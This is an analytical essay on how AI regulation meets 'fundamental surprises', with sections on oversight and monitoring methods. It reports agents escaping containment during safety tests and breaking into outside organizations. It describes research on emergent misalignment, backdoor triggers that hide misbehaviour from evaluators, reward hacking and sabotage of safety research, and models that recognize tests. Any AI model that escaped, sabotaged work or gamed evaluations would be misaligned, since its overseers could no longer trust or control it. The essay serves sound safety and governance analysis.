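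On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed the report and the Commission's response that it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales, so a court may eventually have to decide how far the exemption goes.

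The escape was a fundamental surprise for lawmakers who tied duties to the market. Even an exact forecast of it would not have made those duties apply earlier, and their starting point affects almost every other rule in the Act. The main argument against calling the surprise fundamental is that lawmakers already had the idea of regulating internal use. California's SB 53 already required developers to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the EU's drafters had considered a provider's own use, though they left its limits unclear.

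For OpenAI, the surprise was at least partly situational. Its policy already covered development at the highest tier of ability, and its staff had known for weeks that models were getting out, but they misjudged how far an agent would go. The company has since treated development as dangerous in itself, even pausing its most advanced training for part of September.

The events also confirmed Kwon and Casper's earlier point that internal use gives outsiders few signals. Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but two of the three organizations that Claude entered had not noticed anything when Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. A regulator relying on complaints from victims would not have learned about the intrusions at those two organizations.

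### Review keeps pace with development

Most oversight follows a calendar. Anthropic issues its Risk Reports at intervals of up to six months, and California and New York require quarterly summaries of internal use and a yearly review of each company's safety policy. The EU's rules also require a developer to reassess a model when its abilities change significantly, but Kwon and Casper pointed out that the company decides what counts as significant. They argued that these schedules suit products with distinct versions, whereas a company can continuously retrain an internal system and connect it to new tools.

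On November 5, 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which it had access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could speed up other developers. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August Risk Report had understated the acceleration.

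Five days later, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for automated research, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed. This is compatible with METR's estimate, which is about something that has already happened, because METR estimated improvement on well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns the overall rate of AI progress. Models can improve twice as fast at tasks with clear goals while the field as a whole speeds up less.

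If METR is right about the rate, a six-month gap between reports now covers as much improvement on such tasks as a year did before. Outside checks add to the delay. METR's review of the August report appeared in November, and at the doubled rate those three months would cover as much improvement as six did before. An accurate review can therefore be out of date by the time it is published.

The obvious remedy is to report more often. After the pace of progress doubles, a company would report every three months instead of every six to keep the same amount of progress between reports. If the pace doubled again, it would report about every six weeks. The surprise therefore looks situational, because the company changes only the reporting interval and keeps its method. Anthropic also had a threshold for this development, so it had already identified the danger.

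Scheduling reviews more often stops working when a review takes longer than the interval it covers. If AI does most of the development while people still do the checking, no review schedule can keep pace for long. That would refute the assumption that scheduled reviews can keep up with development, not just the choice of a particular interval. METR's estimate doesn't show that oversight has reached this point, but it suggests that the point is closer than previously thought.

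Slow review also has causes unrelated to the speed of progress. The earliest of Anthropic's three security incidents dated from April, but the company did not begin searching its test records until July 23. It had found all three incidents by the next day, so almost all of the delay of about three months came from not looking. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). More staff and firmer rules could fix such problems at any rate of progress.

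### Training effects stay near what was trained

Developers and their customers constantly adjust finished models with extra training, called fine-tuning. Rules about fine-tuning need some way to identify the changes that matter. In July 2025 the European Commission issued guidelines on when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a developer. As a rough criterion, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. This threshold makes sense if a small amount of training has a small effect.

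Experiments published in February 2025, five months before the guidelines, had already cast doubt on that. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples, all about programming. In each, a user asked for help with some code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it.

The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers were malicious, including claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazis and dangerous advice to people who had only mentioned being bored. On eight questions the researchers had selected, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The 6% figure is a better guide to how common the effect was, because the researchers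 may have selected the eight questions that brought it out. In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached 50% in some cases.

Further experiments narrowed down the cause:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code showed no such effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it.
- When the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same. What mattered was apparently the assistant's concealment, or the intention it implied.
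- Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests behaved differently. They helped people who asked for something bad, whereas the insecure-code model volunteered bad answers to innocent questions.
- When the examples contained insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, the model gave malicious answers only when the phrase was present. An evaluator who did not know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

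Before publishing, the team also showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Because they answered before the results were published, hindsight could not bias their ratings, and few fundamental surprises have evidence this good. However, the survey covered only researchers who chose to respond, so it doesn't show what regulators expected.

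Within months, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, offered one explanation. It compared models' internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found that training on insecure code had strengthened a pattern associated with morally bad characters in the original training text. On this account, the easiest way for the model to fit the examples is to become more like a character who would write them, and such a character would also hold hostile views about humanity. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples of good behavior reversed the change.

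In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of a model's responses were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In a follow-up, the group found that a model could learn to give bad advice on one subject only, but that general misalignment was a more stable and efficient solution.

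Researchers had deliberately made the data in these experiments bad. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested conditions closer to normal practice in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in environments of the kind Anthropic used in practice, where cheating earned rewards. The model learned to cheat and, at the same time, began to behave badly in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the other bad behavior, much as mentioning a security class had in the earlier experiment.

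OpenAI's training had a similar flaw. Its report on the Hugging Face breach found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed, according to The Next Web. One agent exploited a flaw to read a program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received the reward. Breaking out of a test to steal the solutions is much closer to that rewarded behavior than praising Hitler is to writing bad code. The breach is therefore only weak evidence of emergent misalignment outside the laboratory, but it shows that developers can reward the wrong behavior without noticing.

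Of the five cases, this is the strongest example of a fundamental surprise, at least among researchers. The result contradicted a belief about how training works, and it is hard to name a date or quantity that would have prevented the surprise if researchers had known it in advance. The result also affects what an evaluator has to check, because someone who fine-tunes a model on code would naturally retest its coding, and here the damage was elsewhere.

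It was arguably narrower. The affected models behaved well most of the time and were easy to repair. Researchers also already knew that fine-tuning could spill over. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues had shown that even harmless fine-tuning data could weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. But researchers had not expected this kind of spillover or its reach. The Commission's later use of a computing-power criterion suggests that regulators still held the old belief, although the criterion determines who is responsible for a model rather than whether the model is safe.

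### Which of these did outsiders predict?

Many people predicted rapid progress, so some were bound to be close. Fewer predicted that progress would accelerate. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, describes a fictional company whose AI speeds up its work on algorithms by 50% in early 2026 and triples it by early 2027. METR's estimate of a doubling in October 2026 falls between the two. The comparison is loose because METR measured improvement in models rather than algorithms, but the scenario was right about the direction and rough size of the change.

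An undated early article from the think tank CFG, *AI governance challenges part 1*, had already argued that testing can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. A single lie in 100 tests shows that a model can lie, but if it never lies, the evaluator has learned only about those 100 situations. The article compared evaluators to people hunting for Easter eggs without knowing how many there are. It correctly identified this weakness in testing, but it did not describe how a model that recognizes a test can behave differently during it.

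AISI came closer in May 2026 with *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI were likely to become harder. Seven months later, AISI's tests showed that many of these changes were under way. AISI is outside the AI companies but does oversight work itself, so this is also an example of an institution predicting trouble for its own methods.

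Researchers gave early and specific warnings about the dangers of AI models before release. Apollo Research published a report on the risks of internal deployment in 2025, as it noted later that year in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act*. Kwon and Casper listed the gaps in the law in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's disclosure. Both were mainly concerned with companies using models internally, especially for AI research. The escapes happened before that stage, during safety tests. A legislator who followed the advice exactly might have covered internal use but exempted the tests.

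Nobody seems to have predicted emergent misalignment in anything like the form it took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of catastrophe from AI for two decades, wrote soon afterward that he would not have predicted the result. He thought it might even be good news, because it suggested that a model's good qualities are linked, so training one might strengthen the others.

The successful warnings therefore identified a rule that would fail, but mostly missed the event that would make it fail. Kwon and Casper saw that duties tied to a model entering the market would not cover a model that never entered it, and they did not need to imagine a break-in at Hugging Face to see this. An institution that dismisses a critic because the critic's scenario sounds far-fetched may miss a valid point about its rules. Emergent misalignment had no such critic, and the belief it contradicted was disproved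 only because researchers ran an experiment and then asked the model about an unrelated subject.

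## Detecting that a framework no longer fits

An institution would like to find its own mistaken assumptions before an event exposes them, as Kwon and Casper did with rules tied to a model's release. In *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, Wears and Webb gave an argument that it cannot:

1. Nobody can conceive of a fundamental surprise before it happens.
2. An institution can monitor only for things that somebody can conceive of.
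3. Monitoring and anticipation are therefore little help, and the institution can at first only respond and learn.

People can often conceive of an event that would break their framework. When they can't, they may still notice that one of their beliefs is becoming hard to square with the evidence. This gives an AI regulator a reason to spend some of its money on looking for warning signs, rather than all of it on emergency plans.

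### Inconceivable to whom?

In 1988 a graduate student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, got loose and stopped about a tenth of the early internet in under a day. Nobody responsible for the internet's safety had planned for such an event, although it was conceivable. In 1982 researchers at Xerox had published an account of an experimental worm that ran out of control and crashed computers in their own building. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* (2026) reports that no agency was monitoring for an event like the Morris worm, but it goes too far in saying this was because no one had considered one plausible.

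Browning argues in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* that before a surprise, someone involved often has the crucial piece of knowledge but it never reaches the people in charge. Investigators of space shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks have often found this. But they know in hindsight which warning to look for, and they seldom count the warnings that no disaster followed, so their findings probably make surprises look more avoidable than they were.

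Some surprises, such as emergent misalignment, fit the argument. But even Wears and Webb hoped that organizations could develop "requisite imagination", an ability to picture unprecedented events. That hope makes sense only if some of these events are conceivable.

### Watching beliefs instead of events

The claim that people can monitor only what they can conceive of has better support. Bar calls this problem the "streetlight effect". An intelligence service asks for information about the threats it knows, receives it, and becomes more confident that those threats are the ones that matter.

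But some monitoring does not start from a named threat. Wintle, Runge and Bekessy, in an abstract reprinted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), contrasted targeted monitoring, which answers a specific question, with "surveillance", in which ecologists track a range of quantities in case one of them shows an alarming trend. Critics call surveillance inefficient because nobody designed it to answer a particular question.

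Chemical engineers have a more disciplined version, the hazard and operability study. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each quantity in a process. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of deviations such as "no flow" or "more pressure", and may find a danger that nobody had in mind at the start. Ziosi and colleagues warn that engineers developed such methods for bounded systems, and that existing techniques capture the unknown risks of general-purpose AI poorly.

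The best reply to Wears and Webb is that an institution can monitor its own beliefs. It is much easier to imagine that a belief is false than to imagine how events will prove it false. Similarly, the owner of a cracked house can cement a strip of glass across the crack. If the glass breaks, the owner learns that the wall is moving, even without suspecting that there is an old mine under the street. In this analogy, the crack is Lanir's "relevance gap". He held that the roots of a fundamental surprise lie well before the event, so there should be signs of it beforehand.

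This works only for beliefs that somebody has identified. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that an organization's leaders had "forgotten" they were making. If AI researchers had written down "training effects stay near what was trained", someone could have tested it in an afternoon. The methods below therefore all begin by writing down assumptions.

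### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts normally use the key assumptions check on their own assessments. Shapira wants them to apply it to their commanders' beliefs too, particularly beliefs about how much control the commanders have over the enemy. His proposal amounts to four steps:

1. Intelligence officers write down what commanders assume about the enemy's intentions and abilities, and what they expect their own policies to achieve. An example is "our last operation deterred them".
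2. The officers compare each assumption with how the enemy is behaving. They look for slow processes as well as single events.
3. They raise a mismatch with commanders when it begins to appear, without waiting until they can predict an attack.
4. Officers and commanders also examine the warning system itself, because their confidence in it is another assumption.

Intelligence analysts ordinarily try to predict what the enemy will do and when. Under Shapira's check, they would also test whether the army's beliefs about its own influence are still true. At an AI company, evaluators would test the latest model's abilities and also examine the board's belief that it will have six months' notice of a dangerous ability.

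The record so far is not encouraging. By Shapira's account, the Israeli army had used the idea of relevance gaps for about two decades before the attack of October 2023. It redesigned its plans in 2019 partly because it found that its enemies had changed, but its public documents do not describe using intelligence to test the premises of the new plans. During 2023, military intelligence and the domestic security service warned political leaders, in writing and in person, that Israel's deterrence was weakening. They apparently did not apply this to Gaza, so an institution can reach the right general conclusion and still miss the specific case that matters.

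Shapira also sees dangers in his own proposal. "Early warning" could come to mean all intelligence work, and then nobody would know who was responsible for it. Officers who work closely with commanders may drift into confirming that the commanders' policies are succeeding. Evaluators employed by an AI company face the same temptation.

### Signposts

RAND, an American research institute, developed a more formal method for the US Army as the Cold War ended. The Army had been planning for the future by extending current trends, which works badly when the trends themselves may stop. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, set out five steps:

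1. Identify the important assumptions. An assumption is important if the organization would have to change its plans significantly should it prove false.
2. Find the vulnerable ones. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers.
3. Define signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable.
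4. Choose shaping actions, which help to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be an improvement.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare the organization in case the assumption fails anyway.

Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, later used the phrase "load-bearing, vulnerable assumptions" for the ones that deserve this treatment.

Imagination could fail at the second step, and RAND tried an exercise to stretch it. Researchers told 16 experts to suppose that they had been asleep for 30 years and knew only that there had been no major nuclear war. The experts could ask ten yes-or-no questions before they had to work out what the US Army's job now was. Their questions revealed what they thought might change. One was whether the United Nations had acquired enough military force to impose its decisions, which would break the assumption that the Army would remain a main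 guarantor of global stability.

An AI regulator could run the same exercise over five years. Someone would probably ask whether companies still release their best models to the public. If they might not, every rule that takes effect at release is vulnerable.

Dewar and colleagues thought that insiders were essential for listing an organization's assumptions, but that outsiders might be better at imagining what could break them. All their experts worked at RAND, so the exercise only partly followed that advice. They also warned against shortening the list of possible events too early. A planner who deleted the unlikely ones in the 1980s might well have deleted the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe.

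Most signposts are ambiguous. If the United Nations ends one conflict that the United States would once have handled, that might be part of a trend or an exception, and Dewar and colleagues conceded that even seven such cases in a row would not be conclusive. Opponents can fake some signposts. Others appear too late to help, as when an army learns in battle that its weapons no longer work. Where a signpost would come too late, the organization has to hedge immediately instead of waiting for it.

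RAND's evidence that the method works is thin. Dewar and colleagues acknowledged that nothing done in the short term could prove a planning method effective, and they judged theirs a success because Army planners found it useful.

### Leading indicators

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, adapted RAND's idea to industrial safety. Her *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (2015) defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak and that someone must act. Each indicator comes with the assumption it tests, a plan for how and when to check it, and the action to take if it has failed. Someone, possibly in an organization independent of the project's managers, must be responsible for the check and the follow-up. Leveson wants the action settled beforehand because people under pressure tend to explain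 bad news away.

One of her examples is a review body that NASA set up to judge safety independently of the shuttle program. The assumption was that engineers would submit their decisions to it. Engineers might start working around the reviews if they took too long, so a rise in review times was the sign that this assumption might be failing. An AI company whose models write code faster than people can check it could also track review times.

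Leveson also replaces probability estimates with the simpler question of whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. This avoids dismissing a danger because of a made-up number, but it leads to long lists because almost any assumption could fail. Applying Leveson's approach to the NASA review body produced a list of 250 risks, though most needed no continual monitoring.

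Researchers tried a related method at a drinking-water plant and found 43 warning signs, only six of which the staff already used. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial shows that a structured search can find signs that experienced people have missed. The researchers did not test whether the new signs prevent accidents.

### One AI assumption, worked through

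The table applies these methods to the assumption that a model behaves in safety tests as it does in ordinary use. The figures are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What depends on the assumption | Past test scores, and every decision to release or use a model that relied on them |
| Check | Each month, take 1,000 tasks from the company's own use of the model, recreate them as tests, and compare how often the model breaks its rules |
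| Signpost | Rule-breaking is more than one percentage point higher in real use than in the tests, two months running |
| Owner | A named evaluator who can read both sets of logs and does not report to the people releasing the model |
| Action | Stop counting the affected tests as evidence of safety, and reassess earlier results without them |

The evaluator doesn't need a theory of why the model behaves differently. The two-month rule reduces false alarms. If the true rate of rule-breaking is 2% in both settings, a gap this large will appear by chance in about one month in 18, but in only about one in 330 pairs of successive months.

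The check counts only the rule-breaking that reviewers recognize, so a model that hides its misconduct equally well in both settings will pass. The company's own tasks may also differ from the public's. A second signpost could track how often the model suspects it is being tested during ordinary work, a comparison missing from the 96% figure for Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Foam on the space shuttle

A signpost helps only if people treat crossing it as new information, and they may not if it has been crossed before. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* about 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up during its return on February 1, and all seven astronauts died.

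The shuttle's original design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, but foam came off on the first flight. The investigation board found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had usable pictures. NASA classed a problem as "in-family" if its engineers had seen, analyzed and understood it before, and as "out-of-family" if not. Because the shuttles kept landing safely, managers began treating foam strikes as in-family, a matter for maintenance between flights. In October 2002, two flights before *Columbia*'s last, foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster rocket, and managers still cleared the next launch.

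Each foam strike contradicted a design assumption, but NASA had seen so many that it found them reassuring, even though it had not shown that the wing could survive a large one. During the flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. After the accident, the board fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across, which astonished people who had thought foam too light to do such damage.

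The safe landings were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. If n similar trials produce no failures, the data are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After about 110 flights without a loss from foam, that upper limit was about 2.7%, or one shuttle lost in every 37 flights.

Leveson noted that NASA's shuttle program was collecting 600 measurements a month just before the accident, and that none of them helped predict it.

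AI developers can drift in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues reported that many developers judge a new model by its "marginal risk", the extra danger compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Each step can look small and familiar while the total danger rises. Also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline would expose the drift.

People can also raise the threshold for an alarm. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, where a 1984 gas leak caused one of the worst industrial accidents in history, managers switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool. Leveson recounted that they then raised the alarm's temperature threshold, which removed the chance of an early warning. A developer that raises a capability threshold as its models approach it should therefore have to record the old threshold and explain the change.

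### When a test shares the theory's mistake

NASA could have tested its belief about foam with a simple experiment. Sometimes engineers do test a mistaken belief, but the test misleads them because they designed it around that same belief. The sociologist John Downer calls the resulting accident an "epistemic accident", one caused by a technical belief that proves false even though engineers had good reasons to hold it.

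His main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. In April 1988, a large part of the roof tore off a 19-year-old Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant died, but the pilots managed to land. Boeing's engineers had expected a crack in the fuselage to run as far as a reinforcing strip, turn, and open a small flap that let the air out safely. They had tested this by driving blades into a pressurized fuselage, with the expected result. But the tests covered only a single large cut in otherwise sound metal. On the Aloha aircraft, glue had failed, salt air had corroded the joints, and many tiny cracks between rivets had joined up. Repeating the blade test would not have revealed this problem.

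Downer concluded that accidents of this kind are unavoidable, because every test relies on some theory about what matters, and that they are more likely in novel designs. Flight 243 is arguably not such an accident, since federal investigators blamed the airline's maintenance program and Boeing had been warning airlines about the glued joints for years. One passenger noticed a crack while boarding but told nobody. Signs of the problem were therefore visible, but the test that the design's safety case relied on did not reveal them.

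Evaluators who assume an AI model can't recognize a safety test are in the same position as Boeing's engineers. They need evidence that doesn't depend on that assumption. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches. It worked well at first but later failed, and Google ended it as a stand-alone service in 2015. People could see it failing because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later published its own figures. With only Google's estimates, they would have had no reason to doubt them.

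Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson (2019), in *Rethinking Resilience Analytics*, used this case to argue that a data model can adjust to a situational surprise but not to a fundamental one, because only the person who built the model can change its structure. Their claim that even the most advanced AI shares this limit is out of date, since AI agents can now rewrite a model's structure themselves. But an AI monitor that relies on the same assumption as the test it monitors provides no independent check on that assumption.

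### What developers promise to look for

A company's safety policy is the natural place for it to promise to search for unlisted dangers. For the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 such policies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. One criterion was whether the developer commits to a process for finding unknown risks, such as open-ended red-teaming, in which testers are not confined to a list.

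All 12 developers scored between 0 and 10% on this criterion, and nearly all scored 0. On the study's scale, 0 means that a policy does not mention the subject and 10% that it barely does. The study mentions hints of the subject in only three policies. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might turn up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". Developers' average scores across all criteria were also low, with a median of 18% and a maximum of 34% (Anthropic), but only developers whose average was about 10% came near it on this criterion.

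Some policies also focus on risks that are easy to measure or already well studied. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk is that it be measurable. Cohere leaves out risks from autonomous AI because it considers research into them immature. These are sensible ways to keep a policy manageable, but they could exclude a new danger, which is likely to be hard to measure and poorly researched.

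The study measures what companies promise, and they may do more or less than that. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit because it was not in the company's policy. They also did not assess whether the promised processes would find anything. The scoring involved judgment, and SaferAI was not entirely independent, since it had helped G42 write its policy and one of the study's coauthors had helped devise the standard behind the criteria. The study also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

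The result is therefore evidence only that developers had not publicly committed to a systematic search, though they may still search. The EU's Code of Practice goes further than their policies by asking signatories to include open-ended testing for unexpected behavior.

### Would anyone have to report it?

Suppose a model doing routine work inside a company spends an hour writing long passages in no known language, then goes back to its task. Nobody is hurt and no safeguard fails, but nobody can explain the behavior. The table shows how the main incident rules would treat this. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

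| Rule | Events a developer must report | Deadline | The unexplained hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Not reportable |
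| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Critical harm; also unrequested autonomous behavior, loss of weights, failure of critical controls or unauthorized use, if it is demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Reportable only if the developer can connect it to such a risk |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not reportable |

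California's and New York's laws both cover some events that cause no harm, but only if the event shows an increased risk of catastrophe. Developers must judge this using their existing ideas about how catastrophes happen. It is harder to show that a poorly understood event raises a particular risk, so the most puzzling events are the easiest to leave out. New York's clause on unrequested behavior comes closest to covering them. But California's definition has no such clause, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

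American nuclear regulation handles this better by requiring a plant's operator to notify the regulator within eight hours if the plant is in an "unanalyzed condition" that significantly degrades safety. The operator still has to judge the effect on safety, but the rule makes a gap in the analysis reportable. An AI law could similarly require a developer to report any persistent behavior it has failed to explain after 30 days, even if no one was harmed.

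Such reports would also correct a bias in the existing records. Ziosi and colleagues pointed out that AI incident databases rely largely on voluntary reports and may overrepresent events that attracted publicity compared with those that did not, such as an unpublicized hour of gibberish output.

### False alarms

More signposts and more reports mean more false alarms, which waste time and can also give too much credibility to the people who doubted them. In the spring of 1973 Israel prepared for war at considerable expense, although its director of military intelligence thought an attack unlikely. Egypt did not attack. This didn't show that he would be right the next time, but by most accounts it raised his standing, and his colleagues gave his opinion more weight in October, when he was wrong.

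As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator has signposts for 40 assumptions and checks each one monthly, and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. That produces 40 × 12 × 0.02, or about ten, false alarms a year. If one assumption fails every two years and the signposts catch 80% of failures, there are 0.4 genuine alarms a year, so only about one alarm in 25 is genuine.

If every alarm stopped a company's work for two weeks, the company would lose about 20 weeks a year, and it or the regulator would soon abandon the system. The same rate of false alarms would be tolerable if each alarm first led to a less disruptive second check that used different evidence. If that check confirmed 90% of the genuine alarms and wrongly confirmed 10% of the false ones, about 1.3 alarms a year would pass it, and 27% of those would be genuine.

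Those odds may justify suspending one test while someone investigates, if dozens of release decisions depend on it, but they would rarely justify shutting down a company. The second check must also fail for different reasons from the first. If both rely on the same belief about how models behave, both can dismiss a genuine alarm, and the regulator will then trust that belief more.

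## Keeping control before the event is understood

A confirmed alarm shows that a belief has probably failed, but often not why. Finding out may take months, and the AI model may be running the whole time. An institution absorbs a surprise if it keeps its essential functions going before it has an explanation. The hospital that lost its computers did this with runners and preprinted armbands for about a day and a half before anyone fully understood what had happened.

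Absorption matters most after a fundamental surprise, because people explain the event using the beliefs it has just refuted. Their first explanation is likely to be wrong, and so is any response that depends on it. The institution therefore needs to know beforehand which functions it must keep running, and it needs spare capacity that it can use whatever the cause.

### How a system runs out of room

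Woods (2016), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, describes what such capacity does. He starts from the premise that resources are finite and conditions keep changing, so every unit, whether a person, a team or a company, can handle only a limited range of demands. When events push a brittle unit past its limit, its performance collapses. A unit with graceful extensibility extends its range by finding new resources, responses, relationships and priorities. Woods thinks most systems are more brittle than the people in charge realize, because staff quietly make up for the smaller surprises.

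A unit is saturated when it has no capacity left to respond to anything new. Woods wants managers to monitor the risk of saturation by comparing the capacity a unit has left with what current and coming demands will take. By this measure, a team that is coping well may still be close to saturation. Richard Cook found that staff in intensive care units keep track of which patients are "bumpable", meaning well enough to move if a sicker one arrives, even before the unit is full.

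Spare capacity also affects speed. Suppose alerts about an AI model arrive at random, and an investigator needs an hour on average to deal with each. In the standard queueing model, the average wait before she starts on an alert is ρ/(1 − ρ) hours, where ρ is the share of her time spent on alerts. The wait is 4 hours at 80% and 19 hours at 95%. Raising her workload from 80% to 95% gets about a fifth more work done but makes alerts wait nearly five times as long on average.

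A unit can't hold enough in reserve for everything, so it also depends on its neighbors. They can lend it people and equipment, or protect themselves in ways that leave it less room to adapt. Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* describes three patterns of failure, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

Decompensation occurs when a unit uses up its capacity while problems are still growing. A fire commander who waits until the need for more crews is certain will call them too late, because they take time to arrive. Suppose ten investigators at an AI company can each clear eight alerts a day, and the team normally receives 64. If a surprise doubles the number to 128, the backlog grows by 48 a day. Ten more investigators who arrive after three days will find 144 alerts waiting, and the enlarged team will need another four and a half days to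 catch up. If they had arrived on the first day, there would have been no backlog.

Units can also work at cross-purposes, each doing something sensible that makes matters worse overall. When hospital wards are nearly full, they protect themselves by delaying admissions, so patients wait in the emergency department, which then has fewer beds for the next ambulance. Companies can create the same kind of problem for other organizations by not disclosing incidents. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June 2026. The authorities did not hear of it until September. Automated systems can also interfere with a flight crew's work, according to a re-analysis of 18 aviation incidents and accidents that Woods (2025) cited in a presentation on AI agents.

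The third pattern is getting stuck in outdated behavior because it used to work. Woods's example is the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. An AI company would fall into this pattern if it responded to doubts about a safety test by running the test more often.

Woods's evidence comes from case studies of organizations that adapted under strain and others that collapsed. The cases support the practical advice to ask for help early better than they support the general theory. The theory's claim that every system has limits would be hard to refute, and an investigator who knows that an organization collapsed will easily find signs that it was close to saturation.

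### Functions first, causes later

Before 1979, emergency procedures at American nuclear plants were mostly event-based. Operators had to identify the accident, such as a broken steam pipe, and follow the procedure for it. If they misdiagnosed it, they followed the wrong procedure, and a combination of faults might match no procedure. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to develop symptom-based procedures.

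In the version for Westinghouse reactors, the crew still tries to find the cause. Meanwhile, somebody repeatedly checks six functions in a fixed order of priority:

1. The chain reaction stays shut down.
2. The core has cooling.
3. The heat has somewhere to go.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
5. The containment building is holding.
6. The cooling system contains the right amount of water.

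Each check follows a short decision tree that ends in a color. If the color is red, the crew leaves whatever procedure it is using and restores the function being checked, even if nobody knows why it is failing. A crew that is losing its heat sink needs to get water into the steam generators, and it can start before it knows whether a pump, a valve or a pipe has failed.

These procedures reduce the need for a diagnosis but don't remove it. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, observed crews from two plants in 38 simulator runs of accidents that the procedures did not fully cover. In several cases, crews coped because they had worked out what was happening. The procedures also need working instruments. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut off power to most of the gauges, and operators took batteries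 from cars to get some of them working again.

After Fukushima, American regulators and plant owners applied the same thinking to equipment. In March 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered every plant to be able to cool its reactors and spent fuel, and protect its containment, after an external disaster worse than the plant was designed for. The industry's response, FLEX, has three phases. A plant first relies on installed equipment, such as batteries. Before this runs out, staff connect portable pumps and generators stored on site. Each plant keeps one more set of these than it has reactors. Heavier equipment then comes from national depots in Memphis and Phoenix, which are meant to deliver within 24 hours.

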